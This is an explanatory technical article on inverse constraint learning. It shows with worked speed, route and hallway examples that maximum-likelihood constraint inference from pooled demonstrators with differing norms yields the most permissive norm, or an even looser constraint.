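# Pooling demonstrators with different norms into a single inferred constraint

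## How a constraint is inferred from demonstrations

Constraint inference is the problem of working out what people or machines treat as forbidden when they perform a task, using recordings of them performing it. Researchers in machine learning and robotics study it mostly under the names inverse constrained reinforcement learning and inverse constraint learning. They usually do so for a practical reason, such as that an engineer building a self-driving car cannot easily write down every rule that a competent driver follows. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars, depending on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. These numbers are not written in any statute, so researchers hope to recover them from how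 people drive.

Most methods of this kind return a single constraint for everyone in the recordings. If those people disagreed about what is forbidden, the constraint could match the rule held by the strictest of them, the most permissive, the larger group, or none of them.

### From behaviour back to the rule

The mathematical setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward through their actions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and distance to the vehicle in front. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as accelerating, braking or holding its speed. The *reward* is a number for each state and action that measures how well the task is going. For a driver in a hurry, it might be minus one for every second on the road. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀,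 s₁, a₁, …), and its total reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the way. A *demonstrator* is a person or agent whose trajectories serve as data.

A constraint is a set C of state-action pairs that a demonstrator must not use. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a generic model of a car, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A speed limit on a particular road may rule out every state above 100 km/h, and the engine of a particular car may rule out every acceleration above 4 m/s². C includes both the legal and the physical restriction because the demonstrations look the same either way.

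Constraint inference reverses the ordinary forward problem, in which the reward and the constraint are known and the task is to find the best behaviour. It starts from the reward and the behaviour and finds the constraint, C. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes inverse constraint learning from the better-known inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers the reward that an expert pursues in a setting without constraints. Inverse constraint learning recovers the constraint that an expert satisfies while pursuing a reward the analyst knows.

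Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer a constraint by comparing the demonstrator's route with faster ones. If a demonstrator takes ten minutes to make a trip, the analyst computes routes for the same trip that the vehicle could physically follow in eight. If the demonstrator is good at the task, or at least within a known margin of the best, each of those faster routes must break some rule that the analyst has not yet written down; otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells, mark every cell on the demonstrated route as safe, and require at least one cell on each faster route to be unsafe. An integer program (an optimisation over yes-or-no variables) then searches for a map of safe and unsafe cells that meets all these conditions.

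In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use a learned model of the vehicle's dynamics to generate variations on each demonstration that would have earned more reward, and treat them as examples of what the constraint excludes. Scobee and Sastry assume a demonstrator who favours high reward but chooses with some randomness, rather than a near-perfect one, and look for the constraint that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely.

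### Why the reward is taken as known

Inferring a constraint requires a prior notion of which routes are better. Without one, recordings of a driver who never exceeds 100 km/h fit a speed limit and a dislike of noise and fuel bills equally well. Many pairs of reward and constraint produce the same behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field therefore simplifies the problem by treating the reward as observable and recovering only the constraint. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) lists its reliance on a known reward among its limitations and says that the same ambiguity makes this reliance difficult to remove.

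A prohibition and a penalty can both fit the same demonstrations but predict different behavior when circumstances change. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a small example. The shortest path to a goal runs through a certain state and earns 10, while the next shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the path worth 9. An analyst can explain this either by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of slightly more than 1 to it, say 1.5. In a second environment, the detour earns only 8. Under the prohibition, the agent still takes the detour. Under the penalty, the direct path is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is more than 8, so the agent takes the direct path.

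In their experiment with people, Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward, which their method treats as known, from a baseline. They learned a reward based on distance from recordings of people walking across an empty floor, then inferred constraints from recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the floor but also inferred three spurious constraints. Road traffic has no obvious counterpart to the empty floor from which to learn a baseline reward.

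Some methods do not assume that the reward is known. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer constraints from drivers with different, unknown goals, such as turning left or turning right. But assuming a known reward is still common, and it is the main setting in Zhang and colleagues (October 2026).

### What an action shows, and what its absence shows

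Doing something is a different kind of evidence from not doing it. A single observation of a driver travelling at 110 km/h shows that the driver's rule permits that speed, provided the record is accurate and the driver did not slip. If the same driver never travels at 130 km/h, the rule may prohibit it, but the driver may also dislike that speed or commute in traffic that never allows it. Knowing the driver's reward helps distinguish a prohibition from dislike, but it helps distinguish a prohibition from lack of opportunity only to the extent that the analyst's model includes the traffic.

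Demonstrators may also perform the task badly. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* conjectures that its method would then find constraints under which their performance counts as optimal. For example, a driver who was merely slow would appear to be obeying a speed limit.

In experiments, inference methods have both missed real constraints and inferred false ones. Scobee and Sastry simulated 100 trajectories from the bottom-left to the bottom-right corner of a nine-by-nine grid, where the constraints included a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. Their method did not find that ban. An agent crossing from left to right has little reason to make such a move, so its absence did not support the conclusion that it was forbidden. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), Shah, Lisowska and colleagues generated ten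 trajectories from an agent that likes grass and ten from one that likes rocks, on a six-by-six grid where water was off limits to both. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that both agents had skipped because their goals led elsewhere.

We can infer that a place no expert visited is unsafe only if going there would have earned an expert more reward. This condition limits the claim in Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper that it is reasonable to treat places no expert visited as unsafe.

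Scobee and Sastry point out that if the constraint C can be any set of state-action pairs, the best-fitting choice is always the one that forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations. A car that obeyed this constraint could do only what the demonstrators had done. Kim et al. (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-Task Demonstrations*, describe such over-conservative answers as the typical result.

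Analysts look for a *minimal* constraint, the smallest set of prohibitions that still explains the behaviour. They can choose the constraint from a library of plausible rules or penalise each extra prohibition. Scobee and Sastry add prohibitions one at a time, the most explanatory first, and stop when the next one improves the fit by too little. In an illustration from the survey by Liu and colleagues, an expert makes a detour around the middle of a grid. Forbidding the central row explains the extra steps. Forbidding rows at the top and bottom as well explains almost nothing more, so a minimal constraint leaves those rows open. This preference for small constraints comes from the analyst, not the demonstrations, and it favours permissive answers even when the demonstrators agree.

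### Hard constraints and limits on expected cost

A *hard constraint* is a rule that a demonstrator never breaks. Zhang and colleagues write it as a condition that must hold with probability 1 at every time step: P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0) = 1, where c is a function that is positive exactly when the state and action violate the rule. Some rules are clearly hard constraints. Chou and colleagues remark that a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright rather than weigh them against the time saved.

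Other rules work like a budget. In the version that Lindner and colleagues use, each state and action carries a cost, and the rule limits the expected total:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and ε is the budget. Researchers often call this a soft constraint. Setting ε to the lowest cost any trajectory can have turns it back into a hard constraint.

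The two forms differ in what a single observation proves. Suppose each trip above 100 km/h costs 1, other trips cost nothing, and a driver's budget is an average of 0.2 per trip. The driver may then speed on up to one trip in five, so a recording of one fast trip is no evidence against the rule; only the frequency of such trips could be. Under a hard constraint, the same recording refutes any rule that forbids driving that fast.

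### One rule for everyone

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration complies with it. This requirement is harmless if all the demonstrators follow the same rule. Qiao, Liu and colleagues report in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* that existing methods commonly assumed they did, and fitted one constraint model to all the data.

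Newer work relaxes the assumption that demonstrators all want the same thing, which is easy to confuse with the assumption that they share the same constraints. Shah and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating the data as the product of a single type of expert, but the types in their own model differ only in taste. Some prefer grass and others prefer rock, but all must keep out of the water. Lindner and colleagues also let demonstrators want different things under shared constraints. Such methods can accommodate one driver who prefers the scenic route and another who prefers the quick one, but not two drivers who disagree about whether tailgating is acceptable.

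In real traffic, trucks and cars should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead, and Qiao and colleagues warn that applying one type's distance to the other could cause serious accidents. An analyst cannot always sort the recordings by vehicle type and study each type separately, because a dataset of trajectories may not label the type, or may label it coarsely, incompletely or wrongly. Some methods try to infer the types from the behaviour. The common alternative is *pooling*, which treats demonstrations from people with different rules as if they came from one population with one rule.

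A demonstrator's *norm* is the constraint that the demonstrator actually respects, and the *inferred constraint* is the one that a method outputs. Both divide behaviour into an *allowed set* and a *forbidden set*. Norms are *nested* if they can be ordered from strict to loose, with each allowing everything that the stricter ones allow. If truck drivers keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead and car drivers keep at least 20, their norms are nested, because any gap acceptable to a truck driver is also acceptable to a car driver. Two norms are *crossing* if each forbids something that the other allows, so that neither is stricter. For example, one driver might use an empty bus lane but never exceed the speed limit, while another speeds but stays out of the bus lane.

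### The speed example

A small example is enough to compare the methods. A driver picks one of ten speeds, numbered 1 to 10, and that choice is the whole trajectory. All speeds earn the same reward unless stated otherwise, so a driver's only reason to avoid a speed is a norm. The norms are hard and nested. A cautious group allows speeds 1 to 5, and a fast group allows 1 to 8. Drivers in each group choose uniformly among the speeds it allows, so each allowed speed has probability 1/5 in the cautious group and 1/8 in the fast group. Nobody drives at 9 or 10.

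The analyst receives one list of speeds with no names on it. If a share q of the trips comes from cautious drivers, each speed from 1 to 5 makes up q/5 + (1 − q)/8 of the list on average, and each speed from 6 to 8 makes up (1 − q)/8. With equal shares the figures are these:

| Speed | Cautious group | Fast group | Pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.2 each | 0.125 each | 0.1625 each |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 0.125 each | 0.0625 each |
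| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example, a driver with no norm would choose 9 or 10 on one trip in five, so the chance of seeing neither speed in 20 trips is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. Their absence is therefore good evidence of a prohibition. If the reward made those two speeds so unattractive that an unconstrained driver would choose one of them only once in a thousand trips, the chance would be about 98 per cent, and their absence would be almost no evidence of one.

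The only evidence that cautious drivers forbid speeds 6, 7 and 8 is that those speeds never occur in their trips. The analyst loses this evidence by adding the fast drivers' trips to the list, because all three speeds then occur in it, together about 19 per cent of the time.

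## Why maximum-entropy inference learns the loosest norm

An analyst with a pooled list of speeds has to choose one constraint for everybody on it. Scobee and Sastry's method, maximum-entropy constraint inference, chooses the constraint that makes the recorded trips most likely. If the norms are nested and there is plenty of data, the method returns the norm of the most permissive group, however small that group is.

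### How likely a constraint makes the data

The method borrows its model of a demonstrator from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 on inferring rewards. If a constraint C allows a trajectory τ, the probability of τ rises exponentially with its reward:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if C allows τ, and 0 if it does not

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every trajectory that C allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory worth one unit of reward more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The full formula also multiplies the reward by a number β. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always taking the best trajectory. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward. The model is called "maximum entropy" because its distribution is the most random of all those with the same average reward, so using it assumes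 nothing about demonstrators except that they prefer reward and obey C.

For N independent trips τ₁ to τ_N, the probabilities multiply:

P(data | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ if C allows all N trips, and 0 if it forbids even one

The analyst knows the rewards, so the numerator of this fraction is the same for every candidate constraint. C can affect the result only by forbidding a recorded trip, which makes the likelihood zero, or by changing Z(C). The best C therefore has the smallest Z(C) among the constraints that allow every recorded trip. Each further prohibition removes positive terms from Z(C), so it raises the likelihood as long as no recorded trip breaks it. Scobee and Sastry equivalently describe the best constraint as the one that rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would have done, without ruling out anything the demonstrators did.

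If the common reward in the speed example is zero, every exp(R) equals 1 and Z(C) is the number of speeds that C allows. Suppose the candidate constraints are caps, where a cap of k allows speeds 1 to k. Under a cap of k, each allowed speed has probability 1/k, and a list of N trips has probability 1/kᴺ if no trip exceeds k.

Suppose 99 trips are at speed 5 or below and one is at 8. A cap of 5 makes the 99 slower trips (8/5)⁹⁹ times as likely as a cap of 8 does, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰ times. But a cap of 5 rules out the trip at 8, which gives the whole list a probability of zero, so a cap of 8 fits the list better. Caps of 9 and 10 also allow every trip, but they spread probability over speeds that nobody used. A cap of 8 makes the list (10/8)¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a cap of 10 does, or about 5 billion times. The inferred cap is therefore always the highest speed on the list.

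### Ninety cautious trips and ten fast ones

Now suppose the list contains 90 trips by cautious drivers and 10 by fast drivers. Each fast trip is at 5 or below with probability 5/8. The inferred cap exceeds 5 if at least one fast trip does, which has probability 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, about 99.1 per cent. It reaches 8 if at least one fast trip is at 8, which has probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, about 73.7 per cent.

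The odds depend on how many fast trips the list contains:

| Inferred cap | 1 fast trip | 10 fast trips | 30 fast trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 73.7% | 98.2% |

Once there are enough cautious trips to make a trip at 5 practically certain, their number does not affect these calculations, so the table would be the same with 9,000 cautious trips as with 90. More cautious data can never lower the cap, because adding entries to a list cannot reduce its maximum.

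Collecting more data from the same mixed population makes the inferred constraint more likely to match the minority's norm. If fast drivers make up 1 per cent of trips, a sample of about 2,400 trips has a 95 per cent chance of including a speed of 8. A larger sample therefore moves the estimate towards the population's extreme, whereas it would usually move an estimate towards what is typical.

The method also cannot distinguish a fast driver's norm from an error. If a cautious driver once travels at 7 by mistake, the inferred cap rises to 7, and if a faulty sensor records a single speed of 10, the cap disappears. Later versions of the method tolerate some of this noise, but the constraint they infer then depends on how common the violations are.

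### When drivers prefer some speeds to others

So far drivers have been indifferent between the speeds their norms allow. Suppose instead that they are in a hurry, and each step up in speed doubles exp(R). A fast driver then travels at 8 on about half of all trips, up from one in eight. In ten trips, a fast driver reaches 8 at least once with probability 99.9 per cent, and a single trip exceeds 5 with probability 88 per cent.

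If drivers dislike speed, so that each step up halves exp(R), a fast driver travels at 8 on average once in 255 trips. Ten trips by fast drivers then have a 3.9 per cent chance of including an 8 and a 24 per cent chance of including any speed above 5. About three times out of four, the analyst infers a cap of 5 or lower, although the list contains ten trips by people who see nothing wrong with driving at 8 but had little reason to do it.

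Whatever the reward, the highest recorded speed is the most likely cap, because exp(R) is always positive and each extra allowed speed therefore increases Z(C). But the reward changes how strong the evidence for that cap is. If the fastest of 100 trips is at 8 and all speeds have equal rewards, the recorded speeds are about 5 billion times as likely under a cap of 8 as under no cap. The factor is about 10⁶⁰ if the reward rises with speed as above, and only 1.3 if it falls with speed, because drivers who dislike speed would hardly ever choose 9 or 10 even without a cap.

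On a real road, the people with the loosest norms about speed may also be those who most want to go fast. A few of their trips would then be enough to set the inferred speed cap.

### The same result with unlimited data

With finite data the inferred cap is partly a matter of luck. In the limit of a very long list, the frequencies on it settle down to a pooled distribution p, which averages the groups' distributions in proportion to their shares of the trips. The most likely constraint is then the one whose model p_C has the smallest *forward Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p. This is a standard measure of how badly one distribution fits another:

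D(p ‖ p_C) = Σ p(τ) log( p(τ) / p_C(τ) )

If p(τ) is positive and p_C(τ) is zero for some trajectory τ, that trajectory's term in the divergence is infinite, and so is the sum. In this model, a demonstrator takes every trajectory their norm allows with positive probability. So p is positive on every trajectory allowed by the norm of any group with a non-zero share of the trips, and the divergence is finite only if C allows all of these trajectories.

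Among the constraints that pass this test, the divergence depends on C only through log Z(C), so the best constraint allows as little else as possible. When the norms are nested, the loosest norm's allowed set is the smallest one that contains every group's allowed set. This holds whatever the groups' shares are, as long as none is zero.

When 90 per cent of the demonstrators in the speed example are cautious, the divergence is infinite for every cap up to 7, 0.33 for a cap of 8, 0.45 for 9 and 0.55 for 10. With equal shares, the divergences for caps of 8, 9 and 10 are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.31. A cap of 8 fits best in both cases, although it fits worse when the cautious share is larger.

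An analyst could notice the poor fit. A model with a cap of 8 predicts speeds above 5 on 37.5 per cent of trips, but when 10 per cent of drivers are fast, only 3.75 per cent of the trips in the list exceed 5. A tenfold error in such a simple prediction suggests a problem with the assumption of one norm. No single cap can fix it, however, because any lower cap makes the divergence infinite.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same property in language models. Training on this divergence forces a model to give some probability to every text in its training data, but doesn't penalize it for giving probability to other texts. For constraints there is an indirect penalty, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and each extra allowed speed takes some away from the recorded speeds. That penalty is finite, while the penalty for forbidding a recorded speed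 is infinite.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, illustrate how this can affect a robot that copies its demonstrators directly. Experts steer around a tree, half to the left and half to the right. The learner can only represent steering as a single bell curve of fixed width, so minimising the forward divergence makes it cover both routes and everything between them, and it often drives into the tree. Ke and colleagues recommend the reverse divergence, D(p_C ‖ p), which heavily penalises doing what no expert does but does not require covering everything that some expert does. With this divergence, the learner always goes left or always goes right.

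In the speed example, the reverse divergence selects a cap of 5 when 90 per cent of trips are cautious and a cap of 8 when the shares are equal. The loosest-norm result therefore comes from measuring fit with the forward divergence, which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, and not from the data alone.

### Adding one prohibition at a time

With caps there are only ten candidates to compare. In a realistic problem a constraint can combine prohibitions on many states, actions and *features* (properties of a state and action, such as being on grass), and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Scobee and Sastry therefore build up the constraint greedily, starting from none:

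1. Work out how an agent would behave under the prohibitions accepted so far, and compute for each possible new one the share of trips that would break it at least once.
2. Discard every prohibition that any recorded trip breaks.
3. From those that remain, pick the prohibition that rules out the largest share of trips.
4. Accept it if it reduces the divergence between the data and the model by more than a set threshold, and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

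If any demonstrator breaks a prohibition on even one trip, Step 2 rejects that prohibition, no matter how many other trips respect it.

Choosing prohibitions one at a time can miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. After i rounds, the accepted prohibitions rule out at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i prohibitions would have ruled out. That fraction is 75 per cent after two rounds and never falls below about 63 per cent. The guarantee covers only sets of prohibitions that no demonstration violates, so it does not extend to a norm that one group breaks.

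The threshold in step 4 keeps the algorithm from forbidding everything that the demonstrators happened not to do. Scobee and Sastry measure improvement by the divergence because the likelihood shrinks with every trip added to the data, which would make a fixed threshold meaningless. Since only log Z(C) changes when C does, a prohibition that rules out a share m of the trips the model currently predicts reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − m). Their threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a share of about 9.5 per cent, so the algorithm leaves out any rule that would exclude a smaller share of the predicted trips.

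Suppose the algorithm can forbid individual speeds, all speeds earn the same reward, and the pooled list contains every speed from 1 to 8. Step 2 leaves only 9 and 10 as candidates. Forbidding one of them rules out a tenth of the predicted trips and improves the fit by 0.105, just over the threshold. Forbidding the other then rules out a ninth and improves the fit by 0.118. The algorithm accepts both and stops with a cap of 8. If the analyst deletes the ten fast trips and runs it again, it also forbids 8, 7 and 6, each with a larger improvement than the last. The cautious drivers' rule therefore clears the threshold comfortably, and the algorithm misses it in the pooled data because of step 2.

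The result also depends on which candidate constraints the algorithm can choose from. When the list includes ten fast trips, there is a 20.7 per cent chance that it contains speed 8 but not speed 7. An algorithm that can forbid individual speeds would then forbid 7 and allow 8, an unrealistic traffic rule. Restricting the candidates to caps prevents this. Individual prohibitions can also rule out too few trips for the algorithm to select them. If the example had twenty speeds, with 9 to 20 forbidden to everyone, forbidding any one of them would rule out only 5 per cent of trips. The algorithm would stop at the first step and return no constraint, although the twelve prohibitions together rule out 60 per cent.

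The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a version that subtracts a penalty for each prohibition from the objective, while still requiring the constraint to allow every demonstration. The penalty can loosen the inferred constraint but cannot restore a rule that even one demonstrator broke.

Letting demonstrators have different tastes, as Shah and colleagues do, does not help either. Their likelihood assigns zero probability to any trajectory that breaks the shared constraint, whichever type of demonstrator produced it, and their greedy search considers only states that no expert visited. If some experts in their grid had been willing to wade through the water, the search would have excluded the cells they waded through. Their own tests focused on false prohibitions. On a five-by-five grid, the highest of four thresholds between 0.01 and 2 consistently gave the lowest rate of these. This makes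 sense because, with one type of demonstrator, a threshold of 2 requires a prohibition to rule out about 86 per cent of predicted trajectories. Raising the threshold can only remove prohibitions, so it cannot recover a missing one.

### Two tests in which everyone followed the same rule

Scobee and Sastry gave some cells of their nine-by-nine grid a green or blue feature, and let the algorithm forbid a feature, a direction of movement or a single cell. It inferred prohibitions of all three kinds from the 100 simulated trajectories, and they matched the true ones apart from the diagonal move mentioned earlier.

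They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent draws for each setting. False prohibitions were more common with lower thresholds or fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data closely even though many of its prohibitions were false. A threshold of 0.1 gave a reasonable balance, and they used it for the main results.

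All 100 trajectories came from agents with the same constraints, so the finding that more data helps applies to that case. If one trajectory had come from an agent with a looser norm and had crossed a forbidden cell, Step 2 would have removed that cell from the list of candidates, and the other 99 trajectories could not have restored it. Adding more trajectories from such a mixture would reduce the number of true prohibitions as well as false ones.

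The test with 16 volunteers has the same limitation. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked only for forbidden squares. The algorithm did not mark every square of the obstacle, because the squares it did mark already made a route through the others unlikely. Marking the rest would have required a lower threshold, which might also have added to the three spurious prohibitions.

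Every volunteer had to avoid the same obstacle, so the experiment guaranteed a shared constraint. A rug would be a harder test, since some people walk around rugs and others walk over them. If even one volunteer walked over the rug, the algorithm would treat every square they stepped on as allowed, and the inferred constraint would cover only part of the rug or none of it.

### What Scobee and Sastry warned about

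Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if even one demonstration breaks a constraint, the method may learn a less restrictive one instead. They hope future work will relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the constraint, so that an analyst could learn rules people generally follow without first picking out the successful demonstrations.

Cleaning the data is a natural remedy when successes and failures are unlabeled and a trip that breaks the rule is a failed attempt to follow it. It works badly when the demonstrators disagree about the rule. A fast driver who travels at 8 has not failed by their own standards, and inspecting the trip will not reveal a fault. Before deleting the trips above 5 as failures, the analyst would have to know that the limit is 5, or at least have decided that the cautious group's norm is right.

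Even a well-informed analyst would have to delete every such trip. Suppose the analyst correctly identifies nine in ten fast drivers and removes their trips. On average, one of the ten fast trips remains, and if exactly one does, the inferred cap still exceeds 5 with probability 37.5 per cent. In a dataset with a thousand fast trips, about a hundred would remain, and the inferred cap would almost certainly be 8.

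### When actions have uncertain results

The original formula is exact only when each action has a predictable result. A driver who brakes on ice cannot be sure where the car will stop, and may end up in a forbidden state without having chosen to. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that whoever selected the demonstrations left out trips that ended in a forbidden state through bad luck, and adjusting the probabilities accordingly. This keeps the assumption that every demonstration respects the constraint.

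McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, give a fuller treatment based on *maximum causal entropy*. In this model the demonstrator chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) if C allows action a in state s, and 0 if it does not

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected value of what follows, and V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the allowed actions. V at the start of the trip replaces log Z(C). McPherson and colleagues choose a constraint in the same way as before. They rule out every constraint that forbids something a demonstrator did, then choose the one with the smallest normalising constant from the rest.

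The extension adds a tolerance for risk. For each forbidden state x, the constraint sets a limit ψ(x) on the probability that an action may have of leading there. A limit of 0 forbids any risk of reaching x, and a limit of 1 is no constraint. McPherson and colleagues prove that a lower limit never makes the demonstrations less likely unless it rules one of them out. The analyst should therefore set ψ(x) as low as the data permit, which means at the highest risk of reaching x that any demonstrator ever chose to take. (There is also a floor, which stops the limit from leaving a driver in some state with no permitted action.)

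For nested norms, this again gives the loosest one. Suppose cautious drivers accept at most a 1 per cent chance of sliding off an icy road at any moment, and fast drivers accept up to 5 per cent. Once one fast driver takes a bend at a 5 per cent risk, the inferred tolerance is at least 5 per cent for everybody. Whether a driver actually slides off doesn't affect the inferred tolerance, because the limit applies to the risk.

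McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a different, random direction. They report that the method had recovered the true constraints by the fifth round. It added a false one in the sixth, at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and it did not find the constraints outside that area. They fixed the risk limit at 0.25 for both the true and the candidate constraints, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method learns a tolerance for risk, and none about demonstrators whose tolerances differ.

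### The tightest constraint and the loosest norm

Maximum-entropy inference is often described as finding the tightest constraint consistent with the data. With nested norms and enough data, that constraint is also the loosest norm in the population.

The tightest constraint consistent with everyone's behaviour is the loosest norm that anyone holds. In the speed example, people hold norms that cap speed at 5 or 8. The candidate caps that allow every recorded trip are 8, 9 and 10, and the tightest of these is 8, which is also the looser of the two norms. In general, a constraint consistent with everyone's behaviour must allow whatever the most permissive group allows, and the tightest such constraint allows nothing more.

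The tightest constraint errs on the side of caution only about things that no demonstrator did. Where demonstrators disagree, it is as permissive as the most permissive of them, which may surprise an engineer who expects "tightest" to mean cautious. The same constraint can forbid a harmless patch of road that nobody had a reason to drive on and allow a speed that nine out of ten drivers consider unacceptable.

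The tightest cap consistent with the data can differ from the loosest norm. With only ten fast trips, there is a 26.3 per cent chance that none of them is at 8, and the tightest consistent cap is then stricter than the fast drivers' norm. If the only candidate caps are 5 and 10, a single trip at 6 rules out 5 and leaves 10, which is looser than any driver's norm. And if two norms each allow something the other forbids, there may be no loosest norm.

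## When norms cross, the pooled constraint is looser than anyone's

If two norms cross, a constraint inferred from the pooled trips can allow something that both demonstrators forbid.

Suppose Ann and Ben each drive across town in two stages. In the first stage they can take the main road or a bus lane, and in the second they can take the main road or a side street past a school. The main road takes five minutes per stage and each shortcut takes three. Ann sees no harm in using an empty bus lane but will not drive past the school. Ben drives past the school but keeps out of the bus lane.

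| Route | Minutes | Ann's norm | Ben's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, main road | 10 | allows | allows |
| Bus lane, main road | 8 | allows | forbids |
| Main road, side street | 8 | forbids | allows |
| Bus lane, side street | 6 | forbids | forbids |

An analyst pools Ann's and Ben's trips and uses maximum-entropy inference to infer whether the bus lane, the side street or both are forbidden. A constraint that forbids even one recorded trip has a likelihood of zero, so Ann's trips rule out a ban on the bus lane and Ben's rule out a ban on the side street. The inferred constraint therefore forbids nothing. A navigation system that minimises travel time under this constraint will take both shortcuts, the only route that Ann and Ben both reject.

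If C_A and C_B are the sets of actions that Ann and Ben forbid, the pooled constraint can forbid only the actions in both sets, C_A ∩ C_B. When the norms are nested, this intersection is the smaller set, so the pooled constraint matches the looser norm. When the norms cross, the intersection is smaller than either set, and in Ann and Ben's case it is empty.

The trips contain evidence against the six-minute route. Suppose every two minutes saved doubles exp(R). A driver with no norm would then take that route, which uses both shortcuts, on four trips in nine, and the chance of never seeing it in 20 trips would be about 8 in a million. The analyst cannot act on this evidence because Scobee and Sastry's constraints forbid single state-action pairs. A route is therefore acceptable whenever each of its steps is. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints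 Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) uses the same kind of rule, which forbids certain states or actions throughout a trajectory but cannot forbid a combination of steps that are each allowed.

The integer program of Chou, Berenson and Ozay would at least expose the problem, because it requires every route faster than a recorded trip to contain something unsafe. The six-minute route is faster than any recorded trip, but Ann has shown that one half of it is safe, and Ben has shown that the other half is. The program therefore has no solution, whereas maximum-entropy inference returns an answer without warning.

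### How the family of constraints loosens the answer further

The analyst's choice of candidate constraints can also make the result too loose. Suppose a hall is ten metres wide, with a fragile mosaic down the middle. One group of visitors always walks 0 to 3 metres from the left wall, and another always 7 to 10 metres from it. If the analyst considers only single intervals, the smallest one that contains both groups is 0 to 10 metres. A cleaning robot that obeys this constraint is allowed to drive over the mosaic, which both groups avoided.

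The demonstrations again contained evidence of the gap. If visitors with no norm would spread out evenly, the chance that 20 of them would all miss the middle four metres is about 1 in 27,000. An analyst who also considered pairs of intervals would have recovered the gap. The method in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) might have recovered it too, because its neural network is meant to represent an arbitrary set of states. But the network scores one state at a time, so it could protect the mosaic and still allow Ann and Ben's six-minute route.

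Both examples follow a general rule. Let A and B be the sets of trajectories that the two groups allow. With enough data, the inferred allowed set is

the smallest set in the analyst's family that contains A ∪ B.

Pooling intersects the demonstrators' forbidden sets, then loosens the result until the family can express it. In the speed example, the loosening changes nothing because speeds 1 to 8 already form a cap. In the hall, it expands what is permitted from six metres to ten. In the route example, it expands what is permitted from the three routes that somebody accepts to all four.

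Learning theorists call this smallest set a *closure*. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that, like an analyst with a list of trips, see only examples of what a rule allows. It defines the closure as the set of things allowed by every rule in the family that fits the examples. If the true rule belongs to the family and every example obeys it, the closure never allows anything that the true rule forbids. Pooling breaks the second condition, because if we take Ann's norm as the true rule, Ben's trips past the school are false examples of what it allows.

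Some families contain no smallest set that fits the data. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a rule can allow only item 1, only item 2, or both plus exactly one other item. Suppose the items are roads, Ann's norm allows only road 1, and Ben's allows only road 2. Each norm belongs to the family, but every rule that fits their pooled trips also allows a third road that neither has used. When both roads are common in the data, the learner that Ben-David and colleagues propose picks the third road at random from a long list, so it seldom allows any particular wrong one. This keeps the expected error small when one rule produced the data. For Ann and Ben, it would allow an arbitrary road that neither norm allows.

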